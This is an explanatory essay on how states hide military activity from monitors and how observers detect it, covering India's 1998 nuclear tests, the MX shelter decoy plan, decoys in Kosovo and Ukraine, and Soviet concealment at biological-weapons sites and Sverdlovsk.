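Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist BJP held office for 13 days in May 1996. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* (2001), he authorised a test but called it off, with the devices already in the shafts, because his government was about to fall. When he returned to power in March 1998, the scientists began preparing at once. On 9 April they told him they would need 30 days. They settled on 11 May, partly because India's president, who did not know about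 the plan, would be abroad until the 10th. They also ruled out a date in April because the head of the atomic energy commission had a daughter getting married on the 27th, and people would have wondered why he was missing.

The army engineers at Pokhran did much of their work at night. They returned heavy vehicles to the same parking places by dawn, so that an analyst comparing two photographs would conclude that nothing had moved. They shaped heaps of excavated sand to match the wind-blown dunes, put netting over the shafts and replanted native vegetation over buried cables. Scientists left home in small groups under false names, supposedly for conferences, and wore army fatigues at the site to look like maintenance troops from above. The shafts had radio code names such as "White House" and "Taj Mahal".

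Indian experts said at the time that the engineers also timed their work to avoid the satellites. Diamond's *India able to evade satellites* cites a physicist who said this only required moving people and materials while the satellites were pointed elsewhere. CIA director George Tenet told members of Congress that India had chosen a season of frequent sandstorms, which would block the view of the two American photographic satellites. Geospatial World, a trade magazine, reported that these satellites photographed Pokhran only once every six to 24 hours.

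Indian officials meanwhile gave false reassurances. The U.S. State Department counted 20 recent high-level contacts with the Indian government and accused it of "a campaign of duplicity". Very few people knew about the test, apparently not even the defence minister, so some of the officials may have been sincere, which would have made their denials more convincing.

One of the better-known stories about the operation is doubtful. Clark, relying on Indian press reports, describes a diversion at a missile range on the other side of the country, where crews supposedly disguised preparations for a small anti-aircraft missile as those for a much larger ballistic one. American satellites then reportedly watched that range and largely ignored Pokhran. The head of the official American review said he would not give the story much credence. In CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*, American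 officials said that satellites had been watching Pokhran and that the activity there had looked routine.

### What the seismic stations recorded

The engineers lowered the first three devices into their shafts on 10 May and sealed the last shaft at 7.30 the next morning, 90 minutes before the planned firing time. They eventually fired all three at about 3.45 that afternoon. Vajpayee announced the tests soon afterwards, but he could not have kept them secret. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) reports that 62 seismic stations recorded the blast at magnitude 5.2, and that the waves were unmistakably from an explosion. *Monitoring of the Indian underground nuclear tests of May 1998* (1998), by the Norwegian seismic research centre NORSAR, gives magnitude 5.0 from 50 stations.

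The seismic record also cast doubt on the yield India claimed. Indian scientists reported a combined yield of about 55 kilotons, including 43 from a thermonuclear weapon. Van der Vink and colleagues compared the signal with those of known tests elsewhere and estimated about 12 kilotons. Their estimate could range from 5 to 25 kilotons because nobody had calibrated magnitude against yield at Pokhran, but even 25 is less than half the Indian figure.

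The Indian government announced two more explosions, each below one kiloton, at 12.21 p.m. on 13 May (*Indian government statement on nuclear tests*, 1998). Seismologists found no trace of them. The most useful station was at Nilore in Pakistan, about 700 kilometres away, and NORSAR calculated from its data that any event at Pokhran at that time must have been below magnitude 2.4. Without Nilore the limit would have been 2.9, which corresponds to ground motion about three times as large. van der Vink and colleagues thought that even under generous assumptions a blast that small could be no more than 0.1 kilotons, against the 0.8 that India claimed in total. Indian press releases later said that the devices had gone off in a sand dune, and loose sand does muffle an explosion. Either India exaggerated, or it carried out two very small tests that the seismic network would not have revealed if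 India had kept quiet.

A large explosion is hard to hide from seismometers because the monitored party has little control over how the ground carries the waves. A seismic record gives the overseer of a test-ban treaty the evidence it needs. But the United States wanted to stop India from testing, and seismometers can't detect a test until it happens. Only spies, intercepted messages and photographs could have given a warning.

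Warnings from photographs can also be wrong, because preparations for a nuclear test can look like other activity. In August 1997, American satellites recorded activity at a Russian test site in the Arctic that officials reportedly called "a dead ringer" for test preparations. On the 16th, seismic stations detected a magnitude 3.5 event in roughly the direction of the site, and the United States accused Russia of a probable nuclear explosion. The event was an earthquake under the sea more than 130 kilometres from the site. Van der Vink and colleagues blame the mistake on analysts who left out data from stations beyond the official American network. The activity at the site may have been an experiment that the test ban allows. Within nine months of this false alarm, American intelligence missed India's 1998 tests.

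### Indian skill or American inattention

Tenet asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to investigate and report within ten days. The report is still secret, but the CIA (1998) published a transcript of the news conference at which Jeremiah described it. When a reporter asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much was an Indian success, he answered, "About equal."

His evidence for inattention is strong. Only one analyst regularly worked on the Indian test site. The agencies collected far more images than their staff could read, and Jeremiah said there was "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". Officials had also assumed that the BJP would break its election promises, as Western politicians often do, although the party had said openly that it would consider adding nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. Burr's documents show that Vajpayee had even asked Wisner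 in 1996, "What if we start underground tests?" In April 1998 Pakistan's prime minister wrote to President Clinton to warn him about India's nuclear plans. Yet a CIA paper of 13 April, published in Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006), suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, recalls in *Engaging India* (Brookings, 2016) that he skipped a newspaper feature about India on the morning of the tests.

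The agencies had also missed India's first test in 1974, and Richelson finds the reviews of the two failures "strikingly similar". The review of the 1974 failure blamed low priority and poor communication between agencies, and a follow-up called for interpreters to read the images that analysts had requested. India could not have learned from Wisner's photograph in 1974, so American intelligence could miss a test without having taught India how to hide it.

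The argument that India hid its test preparations skillfully rests mostly on the satellite photographs. After the tests, Jeremiah had ten analysts and three assistants spend about five days on the evidence. They could piece together signs that something might have been going on, but similar activity had occurred on and off at Pokhran throughout the decade. India therefore only had to keep the last few weeks before the tests from looking unusual for the site.

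Analysts raised an alarm in 1995 but not in 1998. In the meantime India had improved its concealment and the Americans were watching less closely, so comparing the two years cannot separate the effects of these changes. The final hours before the 1998 tests are more informative. CBS News, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that a satellite recorded clear evidence of test preparations at about midnight in Washington, six hours before the explosions, but that the responsible analysts were off duty and saw the images only after the test. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, however, the analyst did notice the activity and was waiting for someone to review his findings.

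In either version, concealment had failed by then, and slow handling wasted the warning. Even with faster handling, the warning would have been very short. Midnight in Washington was 9.30 in the morning at Pokhran, two hours after the engineers had sealed the last shaft and half an hour after the original firing time. If India had kept to its schedule, the picture would have come too late for any analyst to warn of the test.

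Jeremiah's even split of the blame is therefore fair for the photographs. American inattention deserves more of the blame for the wider surprise, because the BJP's manifesto was public, whatever India hid at Pokhran. Better intelligence might not have prevented the tests. Jeremiah believed that the 1995 protest had probably averted a test, but he did not think Washington could have talked Vajpayee out of testing in 1998.

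### When the gaps between passes shrink

A crew that times its work to avoid satellites needs long gaps between passes. Suppose it needs 20 minutes to hide the work before each pass and another 20 to uncover it afterwards. With one pass a day, it loses 40 minutes. With a pass every six hours, the most frequent coverage reported for Pokhran in 1998, it loses 2 hours and 40 minutes. With a pass every hour, it loses 16 hours a day, and with one every 40 minutes it has no time left to work, even though it can still predict every pass.

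Commercial operators now fly groups of satellites that return to the same place much more often than a single satellite could. Radar closes other gaps. Analysts can compare two radar images taken from the same position to find ground that someone disturbed between them, although desert wind also disturbs sand.

Radar and more frequent satellite passes would weaken some of India's measures more than others. Working at night or in sandstorm season offers little protection from radar, and returning the lorries by dawn does not help if a satellite has already recorded them at two in the morning. But scientists in army fatigues would still look like soldiers, and cover stories, code words and a small circle of people who know the plan do not depend on when satellites pass. A monitored party that can afford it may also build under a permanent roof or in a tunnel, which costs more than working in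 the open but removes the need to schedule work around satellites.

More frequent images also worsen the shortage of analysts unless software or extra staff can keep up. In 1998, two satellites already produced more images than the analysts could examine, and the most important image arrived in the middle of the night.

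## Decoys, from missile shelters to Kosovo and Ukraine

A monitored party that cannot hide an object can surround it with imitations. A decoy works only if it matches every signature the observer can measure. It also has to cost less than the real object, because otherwise its owner might as well build more real ones. In war, the gain is clearest when the decoy costs less than the weapon the enemy uses on it.

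Decoys have to imitate more features of a weapon than they used to. Before the battle of El Alamein in Egypt in 1942, the British army mainly had to fool reconnaissance aircraft, so its decoys only needed to look right. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) counts 500 dummy tanks and 150 dummy guns in that operation, along with more than 1,000 dummy lorries and awnings that covered real tanks and howitzers. According to a French defence journal cited in the article, modern decoys should match a weapon's heat, sound, radar echo and radio emissions as well as its appearance, and should seem to explode and burn when hit.

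### Hiding 310 missiles among 5,500 shelters

In the late 1970s, Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten American nuclear missiles in underground silos. American officials expected that by the early to mid-1980s a surprise attack could destroy more than 90% of those silo-based missiles. The US Air Force proposed secretly moving its new MX missiles among thousands of concrete shelters, so that every empty shelter would act as a decoy.

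Soule and Davison (1979), in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, estimated for the Congressional Budget Office that 310 missiles and 5,500 shelters would cost $34.7 billion in 1980 dollars, including 12.5 years of operation. Each missile would carry ten warheads. The shelters would stand 7,000 feet (about 2.1 kilometres) apart so that one Soviet warhead could not destroy two.

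The study assumed that the Soviet Union would have 5,928 warheads on its multiple-warhead land-based missiles and would aim two at each of the 744 older American silos still in use, using 1,488 and leaving 4,440 for the shelters. If 85% of those worked, 3,774 would arrive. If each destroyed one shelter, 1,726 of the 5,500 shelters would survive, or about 31%. Since the Soviets would not know which shelters held missiles, about 31% of the missiles would survive too, or about 97 missiles with 970 warheads. Soule and Davison also allowed for 2% of the arriving warheads failing to destroy their shelters, which raised the result to about 100 missiles and the 1,000 warheads that the system was meant to save.

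All of this depended on keeping the missiles' locations secret. If the Soviets learned where all 310 missiles were, they would need only 620 warheads to aim two at each. On the study's assumptions, only about 13 missiles would survive, and the Soviets would have 3,820 warheads left to use elsewhere.

A partial leak would also do a lot of damage, even if it revealed no missile's location. If the Soviets learned that 2,000 particular shelters were empty, they could aim one warhead at each of the other 3,500 and a second at 940 of them. Only about 41 missiles would survive. Soule and Davison warned of a similar problem if the Soviets knew that each group of 20 shelters contained one missile. Finding that missile would show that the other 19 were empty.

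The planners worried about satellite sensors and about devices that Soviet agents might hide near the shelters or roads, so they listed the signs that might reveal a missile and proposed a countermeasure for each.

| Signature | Planned countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Weight | Metal rods as heavy as a missile in its canister |
| Traces of rocket fuel | Similar chemicals added to the dummies |
| Radiation from warheads | Nuclear material on the transporters |
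| Heat and sound of the guidance system | Heat and noise generators |
| Magnetic field | Equipment to neutralise the missile's own field |
| Electricity use | The same current drawn at every shelter |
| Messages to control centres | Similar messages from empty shelters at random times |
| Movements of vehicles and crews | Identical deliveries and repair visits to empty shelters |

At an empty shelter, the crew would lower the metal rods into the shaft and pull them out again, as if delivering a missile. Repair crews would have to visit empty shelters and behave exactly as they did at occupied ones.

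The countermeasures accounted for just over $900 million of the total. By the study's figures, an extra shelter would cost about $2.5 million, compared with about $17 million to buy a missile without its nuclear warheads. But the decoys were useful only in very large numbers. The first 2,500 shelters would save only about 150 warheads, because the Soviets would still have enough warheads to attack every shelter.

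The Soviets could also have responded by building more warheads. If they had fitted more, smaller warheads to the same missiles, they might have had 15,000, and the cost of saving 1,000 American warheads would have risen to about $48 billion. A treaty that limited Soviet warheads would therefore have made the American decoys more effective.

Such a treaty created another problem, because each side had to be able to count the other's missiles. The Air Force wanted the Soviets to be able to count its missiles by satellite without seeing where they went. Crews would take several days to assemble each missile in a visible area and send it along a special railway, so the Soviets could count it before it disappeared among the shelters. Crews would build the dummies inside the shelter area, so that nobody could mistake one for a missile on the railway. The Carter administration apparently thought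 this was not enough, and it considered shelters with removable roofs so that the Soviets could occasionally look inside by satellite.

Another weakness of the dummies was that they were all alike. If the designers overlooked one signature, a new Soviet sensor could expose all 5,190 empty shelters at once. Soule and Davison noted that the United States might get little or no warning of this before a war. President Reagan abandoned the shelter plan in 1981, so nobody found out whether the dummies would have fooled the Soviets.

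### Four counts of the tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in the spring of 1999 to force its army out of Kosovo. The Yugoslav troops dispersed, hid their vehicles among trees and buildings, and set out decoys. *Liberation Of Kosovo* (Fisk, 1999) reported fake guns and painted roads. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) described a fake bridge and dummy weapons made from logs and wheels.

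People argued for the next year about how many real vehicles NATO had hit. *True Blue* (Air Force Magazine, 2000), by the Air Force consultant Rebecca Grant, compares four sets of figures.

| Who counted | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
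| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The Pentagon based its figures on damage assessments from the campaign. CBS News (1999) reported that NATO later lowered them because some targets were decoys and others were the same vehicles hit several times. The Yugoslav figures came from General Nebojsa Pavkovic, who commanded the army in Kosovo. He was an unreliable source, since he also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft when NATO had lost two to enemy fire.

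For the September count, about 200 people spent nine weeks checking 1,955 pilots' reports of hitting a mobile target. They accepted a report only if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite image or a wreck on the ground. According to The Independent, investigators accepted 93 of the 181 reported strikes on tanks, 26 because they had found wrecks and 67 on other evidence. They attributed 19 reports to double counting and 9 to decoys, and could not confirm the other 60.

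*Newsweek* took its figures from a draft report by the team that searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter in July 1999 and counted only the wrecks still there. Stephen Aubin's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air Force Magazine, 2000) explains that the team found 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. NATO included the same 26 wrecks in its count of 93 strikes. NATO and *Newsweek* therefore agreed about the wrecks, and their dispute was over the other 67 strikes, which had left none.

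John Barry, one of the *Newsweek* reporters, disputed this with Aubin in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000), writing that 55% of the confirmed strikes on all types of vehicle had only one source besides the pilot's report. In just over four in ten of those cases, that source was the flash of the explosion, recorded by an infrared satellite. By his figures, more than a fifth of all confirmed strikes rested on a pilot's word and a flash. Aubin replied that the single source in such cases was strong enough to remove all doubt, but he did not address the flashes. Barry's argument is stronger. A bomb makes much the same flash whether it hits a tank, a decoy or an empty field, so the flash was evidence only that the pilot had dropped it.

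Aubin said the wrecks were missing because the Yugoslavs had towed them away. Armies normally recover damaged vehicles, and NATO had video of transporters carrying equipment under tarpaulins. Grant says the Yugoslavs used about a hundred heavy transporters during their withdrawal. But Barry reported that the search team had looked for drag marks and debris at the bomb sites and found none. He also said NATO analysts had watched perhaps 90% of the withdrawal and seen only a few damaged vehicles. Aubin answered that the analysts could not have seen anything that left before the withdrawal began.

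Two other figures support the lower count. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, estimated that Yugoslavia had 350 tanks in Kosovo, so 257 would have remained if NATO had put 93 out of action. Fisk reported that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks in the first stage of the withdrawal, with thousands more soldiers still to leave. Under a regional arms-control agreement, Yugoslavia also declared only nine fewer tanks in January 2000 than a year earlier, though it could have falsified its declarations to play down its losses. The number of tanks destroyed was probably much closer to 26 than to 93, but the number of others hit and repaired is unknown.

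Decoys account for only a small part of the difference between what pilots reported and what investigators found. The investigators recognised 9 decoys among the 181 tank reports, and according to Grant they found 25 among 1,102 confirmed strikes of all kinds. There may have been more among the 60 tank reports they could not confirm. Many pilots flew at about 15,000 feet to avoid ground fire, and the search team thought they had probably also mistaken other military vehicles, and even civilian ones, for tanks.

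### Cheap dummies and expensive missiles in Ukraine

In 2022 the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher that Russian forces were eager to destroy. Ukraine made wooden copies, which drew at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks, the Kyiv Independent (2022) reported, citing *The Washington Post*. Estimates of a Kalibr's price range from $1 million to $6.5 million, so ten would have cost Russia $10 million to $65 million. The military analyst Rob Lee pointed out in the same *Post* report, also carried by the Press Herald, that the decoys used up missiles Russia could otherwise have fired at Ukrainian cities.

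The figure of ten missiles comes from one unnamed Ukrainian official, who had an interest in making the decoys sound successful. It has some indirect support. An American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. Decoys could explain this, but so could exaggeration.

Volunteers in western Ukraine made much cheaper decoys by copying the Stugna, a Ukrainian anti-tank missile launcher, in metal, wood and plastic drainpipe. Ukrainska Pravda reports that the first ones cost $78 to $104 each and later ones about $26, and that the volunteers sent up to 200 to the front. In a video from the front, a soldier says the Russians fired about $20,000 worth of shells at each one. If he was right, that is nearly 800 times the cost of the cheapest dummy. Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel and mining company, said in 2023 that it had given the army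 more than 250 dummy guns and radars.

Good decoys also force an attacker to spend more on each real target. Oleksandr Kamyshin, then Ukraine's minister for strategic industries, suggested that after the war Ukraine could advise its partners to protect each HIMARS with three dummies. An enemy who could not tell them apart would have to fire four missiles to be sure of hitting the real one. If each missile were an Iskander costing $1 million to $3 million, the attack would cost $4 million to $12 million.

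Kamyshin said that Ukrainian firms could make anything from simple inflatables to high-precision models. Armies keep quiet about which decoys give off realistic heat or return a convincing radar echo, and Ukraine's General Staff told Ukrainska Pravda that the subject was not for public discussion. An inflatable tank would need at least a heater to fool an infrared camera and a metal reflector to fool radar. Russian commentators said that a dummy Sentinel radar captured near Avdiivka in 2024 was hard to recognise as a fake even from the ground. One Ukrainian company built a HIMARS copy that could drive with a crew on board. Someone who worked on it said that only an expert could tell it was a fake, and only by the sound of its gears. A second vehicle followed the copy to catch people who reported its movements to the Russians.

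Sound and radio decoys are better documented. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones first dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices and suggest that soldiers were there. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk in January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening.

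Careless use of decoys can backfire. A Ukrainian decoy maker told Ukrainska Pravda that scattering dummies indiscriminately could lead the Russians to scout more thoroughly before they fired. He also said that military experts believed proper use could cut equipment losses by 30 to 50%, but neither army has released the records outsiders would need to check this.

Russia has used more decoys as Ukrainian drones have become more common. In November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* reported that Russia was using inexpensive inflatable tanks, aircraft and air-defence systems, some of them from China. The German newspaper report *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) said that the Chinese supplies were growing. The Ukrainian magazine article *Putin Now Has an "Inflatable Army"* (Berezhnaya, 2026)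 put Russia's spending on the models at billions of roubles. Ukrainian outlets have reason to make these purchases look foolish, but the models may be worth the money if they protect real equipment.

Some Russian decoys are meant to be easy to find. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2026) describes dummy launchers standing in plain view near real equipment that is much better hidden. A drone operator who spots the dummy may attack it and stop searching the area.

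A $10,000 dummy is worth its cost if it draws a cruise missile, but it may not be if it draws a small drone that costs a few hundred dollars. Small drones can also fly close and look at a target from several sides before they attack. To be worthwhile against them, a decoy has to be very cheap or occupy several drones.

Ryan and Singer write that deception can now target people, the machines they rely on, or both. Some drones use software to recognise targets, and Russian troops have begun to make decoys to fool it. Miller reported in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) that Russian troops were putting mannequins in trenches. The Ukrainian news agency UNN said in *Russians Have Begun Placing Soldier Mannequins* (2026) that the mannequins were meant to distract drones with machine vision.

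Such software learns from example images, so a system trained to find soldiers may flag anything with a soldier's outline. If it flags 90% of real soldiers and 60% of mannequins, then among 10 soldiers and 30 mannequins it would flag 9 soldiers and 18 mannequins, and two-thirds of its targets would be mannequins. A human operator might notice that the mannequins never move, and a thermal camera would show they are cold unless someone had heated them.

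These percentages are invented, because neither army has much reason to publish the real ones. The mannequins show what Russian troops think might fool the drones, but not how often it works. A mannequin that fools one drone could fool every drone running the same software, until the makers retrain that software on pictures of mannequins.

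## Staged visits to Soviet biological weapons sites

In January 1991, a team of 15 Americans and Britons spent two weeks touring Soviet laboratories. Deceiving them was harder than fooling someone with a battlefield decoy, which is usually seen briefly and from a distance. The buildings and machines were real, and most of them could serve medicine as well as war, so the deception depended on what the hosts removed before the visit and how they explained the rest.

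### A civilian cover for banned work

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and a year later set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that nominally belonged to the civilian health authorities. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, describes Biopreparat in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) as a cover for weapons research, development and production.

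According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Biopreparat had about 40 facilities in 15 cities. About a dozen did only weapons work, and many others did both civilian and military work. Ken Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988, was an army colonel who never wore his uniform. He carried two identity documents, one giving his rank and the other describing him as a civilian.

By the mid-1980s American and British intelligence agencies had gathered considerable evidence of the Soviet programme, but only an insider convinced their political leaders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in October 1989 while on a business trip to Britain. He said in his first interview, with Urban in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993), that Biopreparat had 25,000 employees. He had learned the purpose of his institute from secret documents, but learned only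 after defecting that a treaty banned the work.

Satellite photographs had exposed the Krasnoyarsk radar, but no outsider had seen inside the laboratories, and Soviet officials chose to keep hiding them. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes some of their internal papers, from the files of Vitaly Katayev, the official who had privately admitted that the radar story was weak. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. Defence minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down the next day.

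A day after the American and British ambassadors protested in May, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, an account of the programme that Hoffman calls very selective. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to the world. On 1 August, foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze's notes for a meeting with the American secretary of state included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

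### Three months to prepare

Gorbachev had by then agreed to let American and British experts visit some Biopreparat sites. The two sides spent months negotiating how long the visits would last, what the visitors could record and which rooms they could enter. Kelly regrets that this gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and to invent "legenda", or cover stories, for each institute.

Alibek learned of the agreement in October 1990, three months before the visits. When he asked the defence ministry for suggestions, a general told him to show whatever he wanted in Biopreparat, "but no foreigner is getting into our military sites."

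Alibek says the Soviet side then chose which institutes to "sacrifice". He picked four that could pass as civilian or defensive, and avoided two production plants whose industrial fermenters would have been unmistakable evidence. Kelly says the same four were chosen because Pasechnik knew them well. Both men may be right, since the two governments had to agree on the list and Alibek included Pasechnik's institute because he expected the visitors to demand it. But if the Soviets did steer the choice, keeping the production plants off the list probably hid more than any cover story could. Western experts did not reach one of those plants, Omutninsk, until 1994. There and at two other sites, they found evidence such as hardened production buildings and space for weapon-filling lines.

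Staff disinfected the laboratories at the two most sensitive sites the weekend before the visitors arrived. They also learned set answers. Christopher Davis, a defence intelligence officer who led the British group, said in *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview with the American television series Frontline, that the hosts had a civilian explanation for most things. When that was not enough, they said the work was for defence against biological attack, a purpose the treaty allows.

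The hosts also planned to waste time. The visitors had two days at each site, and the hosts filled as much of that time as they could with speeches and meals. They told the bus driver not to hurry and stocked up on vodka and cognac. The visitors could not film, and the hosts would take any photographs the visitors wanted. Biopreparat's chief, Yuri Kalinin, was a general, which would have been awkward to explain in a civilian organisation. When the visitors asked for him, Alibek said Kalinin was extremely busy.

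### Dents, fermenters and a salt mill

The first stop, an immunology institute south of Moscow, had little to hide. Even so, its director talked for most of the morning and then served a large lunch, which left a few hours for the inspection. Alibek objected to Davis's tape recorder but gave in after arguing for a while. Davis noticed weapons on a guardroom wall, which he thought odd for a medical institute.

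Obolensk, a much larger site nearby, studied bacteria. Its director, General Urakov, warned the visitors that they might have to spend two weeks in quarantine if they entered certain laboratories. The quarantine rule was real, but Alibek admits the rooms were by then clean enough to walk through in shirtsleeves. Alibek presents the warning as a deterrent, whereas Kelly says officials used quarantine to refuse outright any access to the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers.

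The visitors had brought a map, which Alibek assumed came from satellite photographs, and Davis pointed to a building that contained a chamber for testing explosive devices. Alibek, who heard the story from the guide, says the guide first claimed to have lost the key and then said the light bulb had burned out. In his account, Davis took out a torch and the guide grabbed it. Davis recalls that a colleague handed him the torch and that the guide held on to it for some minutes, apparently afraid it was a secret sampling device.

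In both accounts, the torch revealed dents in the metal around the entrance. The hosts blamed workmen who had hammered a badly made door into place. Alibek was annoyed because he had told the staff to say that they did set off explosives in the chamber, but only to learn how to protect soldiers. That story would have been much harder to disprove, because it explained the dents and left only the purpose of the tests in dispute.

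At Koltsovo in Siberia, which specialised in viruses, the hosts led the visitors past steel fermenters larger than any a Western company would use to make vaccines. Alibek saw the visitors' eyes widen. He says the hosts kept them on the ground floor, away from the most dangerous work. Davis says his own small group entered two buildings where he believes staff produced and tested smallpox for weapons.

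The Soviet Union had permission to keep smallpox at a laboratory in Moscow, so its presence at Koltsovo, in Siberia, would have been damaging in itself. According to Kelly, technical staff at Koltsovo admitted working on the virus, and senior officials then contradicted them. Davis remembers that his questions about smallpox stopped the tour for an hour or more while the hosts made telephone calls. Alibek's account of the visit mentions neither the admission nor the delay.

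The visitors asked to take air samples and swab surfaces. Alibek said he could ask for permission, but they would have to wait in Siberia for an answer, and they dropped the request. He had worried for months that they would bring equipment to detect viral DNA, which he thought would give them irrefutable evidence of smallpox. Disinfection and rehearsed answers would not have protected against such a test.

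When the party reached Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, Alibek believed his colleagues had removed everything incriminating. Then a visitor stopped at a large milling machine that had been too heavy to move. A deputy director, Vinogradov, said it was for milling salt. Kelly also heard the salt explanation, but he lists other suspicious equipment there, including explosive test chambers that the staff said were for agricultural projects. Kelly is the better witness to what equipment remained, because he had come to look for such equipment, while Alibek was relying on what he thought others had done.

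### What each side took home

The deception did not convince the visitors, but they left without proof of a violation, which is often all a state under a treaty needs. Over dinner at Obolensk, Davis told Alibek, "we don't believe a word any of you are saying". Kelly writes that the visits confirmed what American and British intelligence already thought, but produced no "smoking gun". In its own report two weeks later, Biopreparat argued that the visitors had seen enough to be suspicious but could prove nothing, and called this a kind of victory.

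Alibek is a valuable witness to his own side's lies, but his memory for dates is poor. He recalls giving a toast on the visitors' last night, one day after the American-led air campaign against Iraq began, which would make it 18 January. Four two-day visits that started on the 14th or 15th could not have ended by then, and Davis remembers a two-week trip. The matching stories about the torch and the salt are better evidence, though they are not fully independent, because Alibek and some of the visitors met again at his house in Virginia in 1998. Hoffman's documents confirm that Soviet leaders decided to continue the concealment, but the documents end in August 1990, before preparations for the visits began. The best check would be the reports the visitors wrote at the time, which Kelly said in 2002 were still classified.

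### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

Bad weather had forced the visitors' plane to land at Sverdlovsk on the way to Koltsovo, and they spent an uneasy night at the airport. An anthrax outbreak had killed dozens of people in the city in April and May 1979. American officials blamed an accident at a military laboratory there, but the Soviet government said people had eaten meat from infected animals.

Soviet doctors brought figures to the United States in 1988. They attributed 79 of the 96 cases to eating infected meat and 17 to infection through the skin, and said that all 64 people who died had eaten the meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and three of his later co-authors attended the meetings and found the doctors' case plausible, but wanted more evidence.

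Their view was reasonable at the time. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and animals south of the city had died of it that spring. The local authorities had acted as if meat were the cause, putting up warning posters and burning uninspected meat at checkpoints. Some of the doctors who defended the story had gone to Sverdlovsk to deal with the outbreak. Western scientists also had reason to be wary of American accusations. In a United Nations newsletter (UNIDIR, 1991), Meselson recalled that the United States had also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons in South-East Asia. Much of the supposed toxin, known as "yellow rain", had turned out to be bee droppings.

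In the same article, published in June 1991, Meselson complained that Moscow had still not let outsiders investigate in Sverdlovsk and said he saw no movement towards visits to any of the suspected sites. He evidently did not know that the secret visits to Biopreparat had taken place five months earlier.

Meselson finally reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and his team returned in August 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) report in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources. They compared a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had used to compensate families, with gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for the victims. They also had pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and they interviewed survivors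 and the relatives and friends of the dead to find out where each person had been in early April 1979. They gathered data on 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

The investigators knew the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, so they mapped where each had probably spent the daytime. Fifty-seven were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, which ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived inside the strip. Of the remaining six, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them there. Tainted meat is very unlikely to have caused cases along a straight line that began at a military laboratory.

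The map also helped to date the accident to Monday 2 April. Five of the victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes for army reservists at a base inside it. The classes began that Monday, and the first known patient fell ill on the 4th. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday. For the rest of April it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings. The readings were taken at the city's airport, but the team got them from an archive in Boulder, Colorado, which the KGB did not control.

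Six villages where livestock had died of anthrax lay further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the laboratory. The dead animals had been the best evidence for the meat story, but their locations pointed to the laboratory as the source. Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister in 1979 and a co-author of the Soviet account, was among the people who gave the team documents about the livestock deaths. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the Soviet doctors who had discussed the outbreak with Meselson in Moscow in the 1980s, co-authored the study that overturned the Soviet account.

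In May 1992 a Russian newspaper had quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB admitted military work was the cause. The head of a committee Yeltsin had set up then cast doubt on this. The map was therefore more useful than the reported admission, because anyone could check it against wind data.

It could not show what the laboratory had been doing or what had gone wrong. Alibek later told Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. The number of deaths is also uncertain. Meselson's team thought the compensation list might include most or all of the dead, but a later review, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, cites witnesses who put the toll at about 105.

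### Insiders as a channel

Unlike Meselson, the visitors of 1991 had no victims to map, but they had Pasechnik's information. Kelly explains that, without an honest Soviet declaration to check, they judged each Soviet explanation against intelligence and defectors' accounts. The visits also confirmed Pasechnik's descriptions of the four sites, which gave the two governments more reason to trust what he said about places they had not seen.

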